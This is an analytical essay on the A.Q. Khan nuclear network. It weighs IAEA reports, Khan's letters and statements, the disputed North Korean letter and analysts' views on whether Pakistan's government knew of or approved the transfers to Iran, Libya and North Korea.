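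The identical copy suggests that the network had access to papers from Pakistan's weapons work as well as centrifuge drawings. The agency did not say which Pakistani institution held the copy. If KRL had one, Khan could have taken it without help. If only the Atomic Energy Commission had one, somebody outside his laboratory probably gave it to him, which would seriously weaken the claim that he acted alone. Pakistan could have clarified this without revealing anything about how its bombs work.

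### Libya's second account

Libya gave the IAEA a four-page history of its nuclear programme in December 2003. In it, Libya said it had decided in July 1995 to revive its nuclear work and that centrifuges began to arrive in June 1997. Early in 2007, members of the network told the agency that their dealings with Libya went back much further, and Libya then supplied the rest of the history.

The IAEA published the new account of Libya's dealings with Khan in September 2008. In January 1984 a senior Libyan official met Khan, who described what a country would need to obtain nuclear material and offered to sell centrifuge technology. The Libyans decided the work was beyond them. Khan met another senior official in late 1989 and again in January 1991, and they reached an agreement, although the Libyans later felt the information was not worth what they had paid.

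Crail (2008), in *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*, wrote that Libya's omissions did not suggest an attempt to keep a weapons capability and mattered only for the timeline of its contacts with the network and other suppliers. The timeline matters a good deal for Pakistan. The offer at the 1984 meeting is the earliest known, three years before the one to Iran, and Khan made it to a foreign official in person. By Musharraf's account, only General Zia, Khan and a couple of helpers knew about the enrichment programme in those years. Khan could easily have acted unobserved, but if anyone approved the offer, it was probably Zia.

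The later order is better documented. Libya first asked for 5,000 P-2 machines and then doubled the number. Parts arrived in large quantities from December 2002, but Libya never got the rotors, so it could not have assembled a complete machine from them. The network found suppliers in 13 countries: Germany, Italy, Japan, Liechtenstein, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Korea, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Switzerland, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. A country's inclusion on this list is not evidence against its government. The agency did not suggest, for example, that Japan or Spain had approved any of this trade.

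The agency concluded that the centrifuge know-how had come from one source and that middlemen had arranged for firms in other countries to make the equipment. This fits what Tahir told the Malaysian police.

### "Consistent" and "not inconsistent"

The IAEA graded statements from Iran and Libya. It explained in its 2008 report on Libya that a statement is "consistent" if it does not contradict itself and agrees with everything the agency has found. A statement is "not inconsistent" if the agency has too little information to confirm it, for instance because the events were long ago, but has no credible information against it. The agency has less confidence in statements graded "not inconsistent". The table gives examples from this report and the agency's 2007 report on Iran.

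| Statement | Grade | What the agency had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's account of its 1987 centrifuge purchase | Consistent | Interviews, a few Iranian documents, the agency's own information on purchases |
| Iran's account of its centrifuge research from 1987 to 1993 | Not inconsistent | Similar evidence, with a university's role still to be examined |
| Libya's account of the 1991 agreement with Khan | Not inconsistent | Few Libyan papers; interviews, shipping documents, Iranians who had seen the goods in Dubai |
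| Libya's account of the order for 10,000 machines | Consistent | Equipment, swipes, interviews, records of payments and shipments |
| Libya's claim that enriched particles came on foreign equipment | Consistent | Pakistan's components, further information from Pakistan, more swipes |
| Libya's claim that it did no work on the bomb papers it received | Not inconsistent | Visits to institutes and workshops, an assessment of Libyan industry |

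The IAEA gave the lower grade to Libya's overall account of its programme. It had closed the issues it had reported to its board, but acknowledged that it could not fully reconstruct parts of the programme's history.

The IAEA applied these grades to statements that Iran and Libya made under their safeguards agreements, so it never graded Pakistan's claim that its officials had known nothing. Under the same definitions, the claim could have received "not inconsistent" at best, because the agency had none of the Pakistani files that might have confirmed it. In January 2009 the United States said it had no information to refute the denial, which amounts to the same grade.

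### The uranium hexafluoride

Libya never made its own uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. It said the network had agreed to supply 20 tonnes but delivered only three cylinders. According to the IAEA, two small cylinders holding about 25 kilograms each arrived in September 2000, and a large one holding about 1,600 kilograms arrived in February 2001. The large cylinder and one of the small ones contained natural uranium. The other small one contained depleted uranium, with 0.3 per cent uranium-235. Enrichment plants leave depleted uranium behind, so this gas had probably passed through one.

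The agency's chemists compared impurities in the gas with records of similar material and found no match. By September 2008 investigators had worked out the cylinders' route, but they did not publish it and could not confirm where the gas came from.

Three years later, the IAEA's *Application des garanties en République populaire démocratique de Corée* (2011) reported that all three cylinders had passed through North Korea on their way to Libya. The agency still could not confirm where the gas came from, but thought it very likely that the gas in the large cylinder was North Korean and that the gas in the small ones was not. Albright and Brannan (2011) noted in *ISIS Analysis of IAEA Safeguards Report on the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* that others had discussed this publicly before, but the agency had never addressed it so directly.

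Tahir gave a second-hand account of a flight that carried uranium hexafluoride from Pakistan to Libya around 2001, when the large cylinder arrived. If the agency is right, the gas in that cylinder was probably made in North Korea, although the flight might still have stopped in Pakistan. His account is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that Pakistani officials let nuclear material out of the country after the National Command Authority took over.

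The small cylinders may be more awkward for Pakistan. Libya told the IAEA that they had arrived with the two P-2 centrifuges from one foreign supplier. By August 2004, officials of the country where that supplier was located had confirmed this. The IAEA did not name the country, but Pakistan is the most likely candidate because it had built P-2 machines in large numbers. If it was Pakistan, its own officials had confirmed a delivery that reached Libya after the National Command Authority, for which Musharraf had accepted responsibility, had begun operating. But the goods could have left Pakistan earlier and been held in North Korea, and the IAEA published no departure date.

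The same report also strengthens the case that North Korea was a customer. The agency wrote that North Korea had acquired some of its enrichment technology and information through the network that supplied Libya. In November 2010 North Korean officials showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker and other visitors a hall of about 2,000 centrifuges. After interviewing Hecker, the IAEA judged that the layout broadly matched a plan the network had circulated. The agency could not visit the hall to check, because North Korea had expelled its inspectors in April 2009.

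### Origin and approval

The agency made no finding in any of these reports on whether a Pakistani official outside KRL knew of the sales or approved them, so it neither accused Pakistan's government nor cleared it. ElBaradei said that Khan had not worked alone, and in his May 2004 report he called the network "of decisive importance" to Libya's weapons programme. In 2008 he reported that network members held information on bomb design in easily copied electronic form, which he called a serious concern.

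Inspectors can often find out where an object was made and which route it took. But this evidence may not show whether the object was stolen or officially sold, because the goods and their packaging can be identical in both cases.

The agency also kept some of its findings private. Libya had received documents on the design and manufacture of a nuclear bomb in late 2001 or early 2002, and the agency examined their paper and printing to date them. The IAEA said that by 2008, with help from Pakistani authorities, it had discovered the "likely origin and transfer route" of most of the sensitive information, but it published neither the origin nor the route. Pakistan's government may therefore have told the agency something important about how a bomb design left the country, but outsiders cannot tell whether that information supported the account that Khan acted alone.

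The agency did obtain evidence of official approval on the buyer's side. In November 2007 Iran gave it a copy of a confidential letter that the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation had sent to the prime minister on 28 February 1987, and that the prime minister had endorsed on 5 March. Iran said this was how it had decided to acquire centrifuge technology, and the IAEA accepted that Iran's account of the purchase agreed with the other evidence. Inspectors had spent more than four years asking questions in Tehran before they got the letter. If a Pakistani leader ever approved the sale, any similar letter would be among the documents that Musharraf had refused to hand over.

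## Khan's retraction and the papers that surfaced from 2006 to 2011

Musharraf never opened the files that he said would clear the army. Between 2006 and 2011, he and Khan each gave his own account of events, Musharraf in a book and Khan in interviews and in papers he had sent abroad. Most of the papers reached the press through Simon Henderson, a former British journalist at the Washington Institute for Near East Policy who had written about Khan for years. Musharraf and Khan were both defending themselves, so their accounts are most useful where others can check them or where they admit something awkward.

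### Musharraf's memoir

In his memoir, published in September 2006 while he was still president, Musharraf insisted that the sales were "a one-man act", as Dawn later quoted him. He wrote that he learned of them in September 2003, when CIA director George Tenet showed him detailed drawings of Pakistan's P-1 centrifuge, with part numbers, dates and signatures. By his account, he took the drawings home and showed them to Khan, who broke down, said he felt extremely guilty and asked for a pardon.

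The drawings show that papers had left KRL, but not whether anyone had allowed it. For Khan's tears there is only Musharraf's word.

In the intercepted letter, Khan also advised his friends in Iran to blame IAEA inspectors for the contamination and to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and he promised them more help once the affair had passed, according to Dawn's summary of the memoir. Musharraf wrote that Pakistani intelligence had intercepted a second letter, in which Khan gave his daughter in London instructions for revealing Pakistan's nuclear secrets through British journalists.

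Khan's daughter Dina called this ludicrous. In a statement reported in Dawn's *Qadeer's daughter refutes claim* (2006), she said the letter was for her mother and gave her father's version of events, to be released if somebody killed him or made him disappear. She said it named people and places but contained no blueprints. She also said that MI5, the British security service, had questioned her about it and was satisfied.

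When Khan's letter to his wife appeared, it supported parts of both Musharraf's and Dina Khan's accounts. Khan told his wife to contact Henderson and described secret dealings with China, but the letter has no technical content. Musharraf and Dina had both described such a letter three years before any newspaper quoted it, so it is very unlikely that somebody forged it later.

### The retraction of 2008

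Musharraf's opponents won the February 2008 elections, and Khan, still confined to his villa, began giving interviews. By May he was disowning his confession. "These are all false allegations," he told the BBC's Urdu service, according to Truthdig's *A.Q. Khan Takes Back Nuclear Confession*.

In July, Khan told the Associated Press that the army had supervised a shipment of used P-1 centrifuges to North Korea in 2000 aboard a North Korean plane. The AP report, carried by Fox News, quoted him as saying that the army "had complete knowledge about it" and that the shipment "must have gone with his consent", meaning Musharraf's. Musharraf's spokesman called this "all lies and false statements". The foreign ministry said only that the matter was a closed case.

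Khan said he had taken the blame in 2004 because others persuaded him it was in the national interest, and that they had then broken a promise of complete freedom. This part of his account is credible, because a cabinet minister had described similar assurances at the time. But Khan was now asking a court to end his detention, and if he had confessed falsely to gain his freedom, he may also have accused others falsely for the same reason.

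Khan claimed to know that the army was involved, but he only inferred that Musharraf had agreed. If he meant the flight that Pakistani agents searched that year, someone in authority was suspicious of the cargo, which is hard to reconcile with the army supervising it.

His date also conflicts with the one he reportedly gave investigators in 2004, when he said that his dealings with North Korea had ended in 1997. In a written statement from the same period he described handing over centrifuges while Karamat was army chief, which was before October 1998, and mentioned no later shipment. American intelligence officials believed that transfers continued until 2000, which gives the date some outside support, but there is no such support for his claim that Musharraf consented.

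Khan kept changing his story. In a television interview in August 2009, he said that he and other senior officials had wanted Iran to have nuclear weapons and had put it in touch with their suppliers, according to Physics Today's *Khan cites help given to Iran*. In 2011 he told Der Spiegel that there had never been a Khan network. Foreign Policy Blogs (2011) noted this denial a few weeks later, when a paper from his files appeared to show him trading centrifuges with North Korea.

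### The letter to his wife

Khan wrote a letter to his wife, Hendrina, on 10 December 2003, while investigators were questioning his colleagues and before he had confessed. Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control analyst, wrote in *How A.Q. Khan Helped Distort America's DPRK Policy* (38 North, 2010) that Khan made three copies. The Dutch authorities confiscated one in 2004, and another reached Henderson, who quoted it in the Sunday Times in 2009 but left out the names of living generals. Fox News published a full transcription in September 2011.

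The four-page handwritten letter opens with what to do "if the government plays any mischief with me". Khan wrote that General Imtiaz Ali, Bhutto's defence adviser, had asked him and a colleague to supply Iran with drawings and components, "probably with the blessings" of Bhutto and Beg. A note in the margin says that the goods went through Dr Niazi, the Bhutto family's dentist, who "must have got money for it". Khan was more definite about North Korea, writing that Karamat "took $3 million through me" and asked him to give the North Koreans drawings and machines.

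Khan told his wife to leave quickly for Dubai, give Henderson and a Dutch newspaper all the details, and say that "the bastards first used us".

Khan wrote the letter as a threat, and a threat of exposure works best if the people threatened know that the story is true, which is some reason to believe it. Another is that he wrote that Bhutto "probably" approved, when a man inventing an alibi would more likely have said that she did. But "probably" also means that Khan did not know. He had an instruction from Imtiaz, who died in 2003, and guessed that Bhutto had approved it.

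Khan wrote in the letter that Pakistan had built a centrifuge plant in China and sent 135 military planeloads of equipment there, and that the Chinese had supplied drawings of a nuclear weapon and 50 kg of enriched uranium. When the Washington Post reported this in November 2009, American officials said they had known about the uranium for decades and had once privately confronted the Chinese, who denied it, according to Physics Today's *Khan documents confirms Chinese help in nuclear weapon research* (2009). AFP's *Pakistan rejects report of bomb-grade uranium from China* (2009) reported that Pakistan called the story baseless and said it was timed to malign Pakistan and China.

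Khan was therefore probably right about the uranium. If he was also right about the plant in China, his laboratory had already exported centrifuge technology on military aircraft with the state's approval. Air force crews would then have had less reason to find KRL's later crates odd, and Khan would have had a precedent for thinking that a general's word was enough authorization.

### The written statement

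Khan also wrote a much longer account for Pakistani investigators, which Lewis dates to March 2004, a month after the televised confession. The Post quoted it in stories in 2009 and 2010, and Fox published the text in 2011 as a thirteen-page confession, although Lewis counts eleven pages. It is hardly a confession, since Khan wrote in *A.Q. Khan's Thirteen-Page Confession* that he had "done nothing against the interests of Pakistan".

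In Khan's account, Beg promised the Iranians a few nuclear weapons and the technology in 1989 or 1990 if they paid Pakistan's defence budget for ten years. An Iranian commander flew in to collect the weapons. Admiral Iftikhar Sirohey, who chaired the joint chiefs of staff, talked his way out of the commitment, but Beg kept pressing Bhutto and Imtiaz. Imtiaz then told Khan to pack up the components of two discarded P-1 machines with two sets of drawings, and Niazi passed them on. In a postscript, Khan said he had agreed to help Iran only if the government approved, and knew that Imtiaz "must have obtained clearance from the Prime Minister". For Libya, he relied on Niazi, who told him that Bhutto had approved that help too.

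The goods in Khan's account match what Iran told the IAEA it had received, but the dates do not. Iran bought its first drawings and sample parts in 1987, when Zia ruled Pakistan, Beg did not yet command the army and Bhutto was in opposition. Libya later said Khan first offered it centrifuge technology in January 1984. Bhutto may have approved something afterwards, but she cannot have approved the start of either relationship, and Khan left both beginnings out.

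Khan gave far more detail about North Korea. He wrote that Pakistan had fallen behind on its payments for missiles in 1996, and that somebody at army headquarters suggested the North Koreans pay a general to release the money. The general handed back a suitcase containing half a million dollars. Khan wrote that Karamat, then chief of the general staff, heard of this and asked for the money himself, for "secret army funds". After Karamat became army chief, he wanted more. The North Koreans offered another $2.5 million if Pakistan would help them with enrichment. Khan said Karamat agreed, and that he himself then gave the North Koreans 20 old P-1 machines and four P-2s and took the cash to Karamat's official residence. In a separate account for Henderson, Khan described a canvas bag and three cartons, one with fruit on top.

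The statement includes an admission that damages both Khan and the state. Asked about the destruction of documents and gate passes, Khan said he had advised people not to keep papers that could "implicate Pakistan" in transfers to North Korea. The passes would have been among the best evidence of who took what out of Kahuta. Musharraf had said in February 2004 that the evidence was all in documents, but if people took Khan's advice, some of the most useful ones were already gone.

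### The quarrel over the Post's stories

The Post's third story, on 14 March 2010, led with Beg's alleged promise of bombs to Iran. David Albright and Paul Brannan of the Institute for Science and International Security criticized the story in *The Price of Getting Documents from A.Q. Khan*. They noted that the Post had sent reporters to Pakistan and still could not confirm the promise. Beg denied it, and Pakistan had so little weapons-grade uranium in 1989 and 1990 that it was unlikely to give bombs away. They also objected that the centrifuge parts Iran supposedly received instead of bombs came two years after the IAEA's date for the sale. They suggested that Khan had played down the 1987 sale because he was heavily involved in it.

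The objection about dates is the stronger of the two because it rests on the IAEA's evidence from Iran. The shortage of uranium makes a gift of bombs unlikely, but a reckless general can promise bombs he does not have, and by Khan's own account nobody delivered any.

Albright and Brannan also questioned Henderson, who they said had treated Khan's tales leniently since the early 1990s because he wanted Khan's help with a biography. In Arms Control Wonk's *Leaks and Motives of AQ Khan* (2010), Lewis called Khan "a perp, trying to save his own skin", who wanted to show that senior officials had approved everything he did and that it had all served Pakistan.

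In Phronesisaical's *Journalism 101* (2010), a scientist who blogs complained that the Post said it had "independently verified" Khan's authorship without explaining how. Verifying who wrote a document also doesn't verify its contents. When critics asked to see the papers, the Post's reporter R. Jeffrey Smith replied that they were "in essence, Mr. Henderson's to release". Henderson later released several through Fox, which allowed others to check them. But in Arms Control Wonk's *Where Are The Rest of Khan's Docs?* (2011), Lewis found that the Post had quoted at least three documents missing from that set.

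Henderson answered the doubts about Khan by arguing that the official story was even harder to believe. He told The Washington Times in 2010 that he had always found it hard to accept that the military did not know about the deals. Musharraf claimed that he first learned of them from the Americans in 2003, which Husain Haqqani, Pakistan's ambassador in Washington by 2010, had earlier called "incredible." Neither man had new evidence, but both had a fair point, since disproving Khan's version does not prove Musharraf's.

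On 15 March, Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2010) called the Post's story "yet another repackaging of fiction" and Khan "a closed chapter". That month, government lawyers also asked the Lahore High Court to stop Khan from talking to the foreign press, saying the stories had "national security implications". Khan had already called the latest story a pack of lies.

The government's petition mentioned damage to relations with Iran and Iraq, but the analyst Joshua Pollack suspected that the Post's stories were a pretext. In Arms Control Wonk's *The Media, Generals, & Passion of AQ Khan* (2010), he noted that the lawyers filed the petition hours before the court was due to rule on Khan's travel restrictions. He thought an earlier story had worried the government more. In December 2009, the Post had reported Khan's claim that the officials who approved his help to North Korea included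 Khalid Kidwai, the general who still ran the nuclear secretariat. Within weeks, the prime minister met with military and intelligence chiefs, including Kidwai, to discuss Khan, and Khan was back under house arrest by the end of January.

### The North Korean letter

In July 2011 the Post published a one-page letter in English to Khan, dated 15 July 1998 and signed in the name of Jon Byong Ho, the North Korean party secretary in charge of arms. The writer congratulated Khan on Pakistan's nuclear tests and reported that Karamat had received $3 million and another general, Zulfiqar Khan, had received half a million dollars and "3 diamond and ruby sets". He asked Khan to give "the agreed documents, components, etc." to a North Korean official so they could go back on the plane that was bringing missile parts. Waraich (2011) observed in *Scientist claims North Korea paid Pakistan for nuclear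 secrets* that the letter never mentions nuclear technology.

Khan had given the letter to Henderson in 2007. Henderson told The New York Times that he suspected Khan saw it as an insurance policy, and that it could "completely reverse the accepted narrative that he was a rogue agent" (*Pakistani Army Linked, in Letter, to Nuclear Sale*, 2011).

Both generals denied the allegations. Karamat told the Guardian that there was "no reason on earth" to pay him for something he could not deliver, according to the copy of its report in Pakieznews' *Pakistani generals 'helped sell nuclear secrets'* (2011). Zulfiqar Khan told the news agency APP, whose report Dawn carried, that the letter had no letterhead, that the missile contract predated his time at headquarters, and that A.Q. Khan's eleven-page account did not mention him. He was right about the account, and A.Q. Khan's letter to his wife does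 not name him either.

That omission is odd whether Khan forged the letter or it is genuine. If he forged it to support his story, he had no clear reason to add a general whom the story left out, and if it is genuine, he left out a general who had taken jewels even though he was accusing other generals.

News reports differed on whether anyone had authenticated the letter. Rediff wrote that, according to the Post, senior American and Western officials had confirmed it. But the Post itself wrote, in a story reprinted in North Korean Economy Watch's *A.Q. Kahn claims Pakistan military sold nuclear technology to the DPRK*, that it could not independently verify the details. An unnamed senior American official told the Post that government experts thought the signature appeared authentic and the substance was "consistent with our knowledge". Olli Heinonen, who had led the IAEA's investigation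 of Khan, said the letter resembled other North Korean notes he had seen, which also tended to lack a letterhead.

The doubters pointed to the letter's format and wording. Tad Farrell, who ran a news site on North Korea, collected their points in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Did North Korea really bribe Pakistan?* (2011). North Korean correspondence after 1997 used the country's own calendar, sometimes with the Western date beside it, but this letter had only the Western date. The doubters also found its English too natural for a North Korean translator. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American non-proliferation official, thought phrases such as "I am hoping" sounded South Asian, and had never seen North Koreans leave the apostrophe out of "Korean Workers' Party". Recording a bribe in writing also seemed reckless.

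An unnamed specialist whose analysis Lewis published in Arms Control Wonk's *Memo from Jon Byong Ho* (2011) thought the letter was probably real, because parts of it hurt Khan. It shows him personally running the trade at a time when he was blaming foreign suppliers. The letter's writer also accused the ISI of helping in an attempt to kill the North Korean representative in Islamabad, whose wife had been shot dead. That accusation fits poorly with the idea that the whole military was running the trade, so a forger trying to prove that the army was behind Khan would probably have left it out.

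Specialists were still arguing about the letter in April 2012, partly because they had so little to compare it with. In *DPRK GDAE Stationery*, Lewis (2012) had reviewed North Korea's correspondence with the IAEA and found that the messages came by telex. Foreign Policy's *A North Korean in Iran* reports that Jon has since died. The New York Times had written that only he could confirm that the letter was authentic.

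Even if Jon wrote the letter, it is probably weaker evidence against Karamat than its publication suggested. By Khan's account, he collected the cash from the North Koreans and personally delivered it to Karamat. Jon could therefore have known that the North Koreans handed over the money, but he depended on Khan to know whether it reached Karamat, and Khan could have kept it. Pakistani officials told the Post that they had found no trace of the money in Karamat's accounts, though the army also used secret accounts that might not have shown up. Albright disagreed with Henderson and told the Associated Press that the letter showed Khan was a rogue agent who had supplied North Korea without official approval.

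Musharraf had made Karamat ambassador to Washington ten months after the ISI questioned him in 2004, and American intelligence agencies had examined reports that he sold nuclear equipment for cash. Officials told the Post that the agencies reached no conclusion because Karamat denied the allegation and they could not question Khan.

### The Pakistani intelligence report

The papers that Fox released in September 2011 included an undated report on the ISI's investigation, which also came from Henderson. Sources quoted by Fox News said Pakistan had circulated the report to Western intelligence agencies after refusing to let them question Khan. Pakistani officials did not answer Fox's requests to discuss Khan's claims.

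The report, which Fox News published in full, contradicts what Musharraf told the public. According to the report, Beg had favoured close nuclear cooperation with Iran in return for money for the defence budget, and Bhutto's government came under heavy pressure to agree. KRL then gave Iran drawings and components on the "decision/approval/directive" of Imtiaz, the prime minister's adviser on defence and nuclear matters. The report attributes the affair to loose arrangements in the early days and to the "personal obligations of previous governments" to the countries concerned.

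If the report is genuine, Pakistan told foreign intelligence agencies that a senior official had approved help to Iran while its president publicly denied that any government had been involved.

The admission was convenient, since Imtiaz was dead, Bhutto was Musharraf's rival, and Beg had long since retired. It mentioned neither China nor North Korea, and North Korea was the one customer that would have required discussion of Karamat, whom the ISI had questioned, and of the years when Musharraf commanded the army.

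The report is also not clearly independent of Khan. Its authors had questioned him, and they repeat, sometimes nearly in his words, his excuses that the parts were old and discarded, that the buyers were too backward to use them, and that the purpose was friendly relations. They also wrongly place the Iranian deal under Bhutto. They may simply have accepted his version, but not on every point, because they reported that he could draw on a Dubai account in a false name which held some of the Iranian and Libyan money.

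### Two hundred kilograms of plutonium

Khan's written statement contains one of his few claims that can be tested against numbers. He wrote that North Korea already had a few nuclear weapons when he helped it, because the Russians had given it 200 kg of plutonium and weapon designs in the mid-1950s. He attributed this account to the superior of the North Korean representative in Pakistan.

In Arms Control Wonk's *AQ Khan Documents* (2011), Lewis checked the 200 kg figure against Anatoli Diakov's history of Soviet plutonium production. The Soviet Union produced 349 kg in 1955 and lost about 13 per cent in processing, which left roughly 304 kg. The gift would have taken about two thirds of that. Even in 1959, when production had reached 1,210 kg, it would have taken nearly a fifth. By the IAEA's rule of thumb of 8 kg for a bomb, Moscow would have given away enough for 25 weapons while racing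 to build its own arsenal. Historians working in the Soviet archives found no hint of such a transfer.

The story is almost certainly false, though Khan may not have made it up. He said a North Korean had told him, and a North Korean official had good reason to boast. But the boast was useful to Khan, because a country that already had the bomb could not have got it from him, and he repeated it without any sign of doubt.

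Khan similarly claimed that his hosts showed him three dismantled bombs when he visited North Korea in 1999. Lewis calculated that three bombs would have needed at least 14.4 kg of plutonium, even with a design that used little of it, but American intelligence estimated that North Korea had no more than 8.5 kg. Siegfried Hecker, the American scientist who later saw North Korea's centrifuges, told the Post that the claim was "a nice way to cover his own tracks".

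These tests cover what Khan said about North Korea's bombs, which he knew about mostly from others. But he knew first-hand whether Karamat had taken money from him, so if Karamat took none, Khan lied and was not just mistaken.

### What has support from other people

| Khan's claim | Support from others | What rests on Khan |
|---|---|---|
| China gave Pakistan enriched uranium | American officials had known of it for decades | The centrifuge plant and the 135 planeloads |
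| Beg wanted to give Iran nuclear technology | The American officials Oakley and Rowen; Nisar Ali Khan, an aide to Nawaz Sharif | The promise of finished bombs |
| Imtiaz approved help to Iran | The Pakistani intelligence report, which may repeat Khan | Any approval by Bhutto |
| North Koreans learned about centrifuges at KRL | Musharraf's memoir; Hecker's description of North Korea's machines | The exact number and type of machines supplied |
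| North Korea paid Karamat | Heinonen had heard of payments to officers from senior Pakistanis; American officials knew of the dispute over missile payments | That Karamat received anything |
| The army knew of a flight in 2000 | American intelligence on transfers that year | The army's supervision and Musharraf's consent |

Nisar Ali Khan's evidence is useful because he gave it before the televised confession and years before any of A.Q. Khan's papers came out. He told the Post in January 2004 that Beg had approached him in 1991 with a proposal to sell nuclear technology to Iran. Like Oakley's account, this concerns a later deal than the 1987 sale. It shows that an army chief was willing to make such a trade, but not that he knew A.Q. Khan's associates had already made one.

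Heinonen's account is the best evidence for the payments, but it is second-hand. His sources were senior Pakistanis, who may have heard the story from Khan.

Khan also kept a diary from 1976, which could be better evidence than anything he wrote under investigation. Entries from 1987 or 1996, before he had reason to blame anyone, could show whether he believed then that he had permission. Henderson read the diary and began to describe it after Khan died in October 2021. In *What AQ Khan's Diaries Tell About Pakistan's Drive for a Nuclear Bomb*, Henderson (2021) doubted that it would tell American intelligence anything new, and suspected that governments had withheld the full story because they needed Pakistan's help.

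## Private, tolerated or approved: how analysts read the record and what the law makes of each reading

Few people have read Khan's diary, and Pakistan's own files are closed. Analysts have therefore relied on customers' records, middlemen's testimony and the memories of retired officials to judge who knew of the sales. Some conclude that Khan traded without the state's knowledge. Others think that people in the government or army knew and let him carry on, perhaps for a share of the money, and a smaller group thinks that the state approved the sales.

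The disagreement matters less in law than Pakistan's denial implied, because a state can be responsible for what its officials do against orders. Pakistan had a better defence than the claim that nobody authorised Khan, since hardly any international rule forbade the sales until 2004.

### Khan on his own

Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired brigadier who once headed arms control policy in Pakistan's nuclear secretariat, has made the fullest case that nobody approved A.Q. Khan's sales. In *Eating Grass* (2012) he accepts that the state set up the operation that bought centrifuge parts for Pakistan. He argues that A.Q. Khan then built a parallel business out of greed and hubris, and that the authorities were "shocked to discover the extent and reach" of its sales.

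He interviewed Beg, Musharraf and Kidwai, among many other officers and scientists, but not A.Q. Khan. Those three had more reason than almost anyone to say they were shocked. Michael Krepon, who had worked closely with the author for years, called the book semiofficial in his Arms Control Today review, *South Asia's Distinctive Arms Race*. He was "not entirely convinced" that every sale lacked official sanction, particularly the sales to Iran while Beg was army chief.

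The IISS dossier of 2007 helps to explain how Khan could have found goods to sell without asking anyone. Its chapter on exports, which the blogger Tahir reposted, describes how KRL moved to the P-2 centrifuge in the mid-1980s, which left it with surplus P-1 machines. Khan also ordered many more components than Pakistan needed, apparently without anyone noticing, and some of them may have gone straight to Dubai. No other organisation in the country had KRL's import and export privileges, and only the president had the authority to question Khan's shipments. This shields most of the government from blame, but not Zia and Ghulam Ishaq Khan, who held the presidency from the first sale until 1993. The ISI had warned Ghulam Ishaq Khan about the meetings in Dubai.

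The journalist Gordon Corera also thought that Khan was "on the whole" a lone actor. In the talk published by Carnegie Council, he said that Khan was not in the Dubai hotel room where his associates sold centrifuge designs to Iran in 1987 and received less than a quarter of the money. The European businessmen there had grown rich supplying Pakistan and wanted more customers. If they drove the deal, they did not need to consult anybody in Islamabad.

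One of those businessmen, Gotthard Lerch, also tried to sell centrifuge designs to South Africa in 1989, but the apartheid government thought the price too high. *Parsing the Hype* (2010), the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's summary of a discussion between David Albright and the political scientist Matthew Kroenig, describes the attempt. It is hard to see what Pakistani policy the sale would have served, and Lerch may not have asked Khan about it.

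The bomb design that reached Libya may be evidence that Khan had help. *Closure of the Pakistan-Based A. Q. Khan Network Case* (Mishra, 2006) quotes Musharraf's claim that Khan knew only how to enrich uranium and nothing about making a bomb. If that was true, Mishra points out, it is unclear how the design got from Pakistan to Libya.

But Musharraf was almost certainly wrong. According to the IISS, KRL had gone beyond its mandate and worked on bomb design, trigger mechanisms and turning uranium gas into metal, apparently with Zia's private permission. The Libyan papers included handwritten English notes of lectures by Chinese weapons experts. Albright and Hinderstein thought the note-takers worked for Khan, because they had added remarks mocking Munir Khan's rival programme. Khan could therefore have taken the design from his own laboratory's files. The same may be true of the uranium-metal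 document found in Iran, so neither the design nor that document shows that he had an accomplice in the Atomic Energy Commission.

### Tolerated, and perhaps paid for

Frontline's *A state in denial* (2005) reported that, a year after Khan's confession, most analysts doubted he could have traded for nearly two decades without at least tacit acceptance from parts of the establishment. Mark Fitzpatrick, the dossier's editor, likewise told Congress in his testimony, *Nuclear Black Markets* (2007), that Khan had "blurred the lines" between private crime and state-authorised activity.

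According to the IISS, several of Benazir Bhutto's advisers, including Imtiaz Ali and her military secretary, reportedly encouraged meetings between Khan and the Iranians. Bhutto reportedly knew of nuclear discussions with Iran during both her terms. The president, the prime minister and the army chief were undermining one another, and Khan had a fairly free hand as long as he kept producing results and did not alienate all three.

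The IISS adds that sales to Iran grew after Beg, Bhutto and Ghulam Ishaq Khan had left power, which suggests that A.Q. Khan did not depend on their support. This is a good argument for Beg, who retired in 1991, and for Ghulam Ishaq Khan, who resigned as president in July 1993. But it fails for Bhutto, because she returned to office that October, a few months before the second round of deliveries began.

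Corera gave the most convincing account of how toleration might have worked. Khan wanted a missile for KRL, partly to beat the Commission, which was developing its own. Officials might have told him to "do what it takes", knowing roughly what that meant, without ordering him to trade centrifuges to North Korea. Nobody would have had to sign anything, and the officials could later say they had approved a missile purchase.

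Corera also said that the ISI "clearly knew what was going on", though he distinguished knowing from giving orders. He based this on ISI reports that began in the late 1980s. As the IISS describes them, the reports covered Khan's suspicious contacts and wealth, so they show that the ISI had reason to suspect exports but not that it knew of them.

James Lawler, who ran CIA operations against the network, made the strongest recent statement. He told an interviewer in November 2025 that Khan had "certain Pakistani generals and leaders on his payroll", but that this did not make the sales state policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Ex-CIA Officer Says Pakistani Generals Were On AQ Khan's Payroll* (2025). Lawler served in the CIA until 2005 and had probably seen much of the intelligence on Khan, but he named no general and gave no dates. American agencies had examined the reports about one general,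 Karamat, without reaching a conclusion, so Lawler either knew of other cases or was more certain than the agencies were.

A general who takes money to ignore a sale is hiding it from the state. If the money instead went into secret army funds, as Khan claimed Karamat intended, the army itself was being paid. Lawler's word "payroll" suggests private bribes. In that case, Khan's claim that his superiors approved and the government's claim that it knew nothing would both be partly true.

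### Approved by the state

Kroenig argues that states spread nuclear technology more for strategic reasons than for money. They help countries that share their enemies, as the Soviet Union helped China from 1958 to 1960, France helped Israel from 1959 to 1965, and China later helped Pakistan. His book *Exporting the Bomb* discusses "A. Q. Khan's Pakistan" as a supplier.

He defines sensitive nuclear assistance as state-sponsored, according to the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, so a private sale by Khan would not count. Classifying Pakistan as a supplier in this sense therefore assumes that the state was behind the sales and cannot be evidence that it was. The theory is still useful because it indicates when Pakistan would have had a reason to approve such sales.

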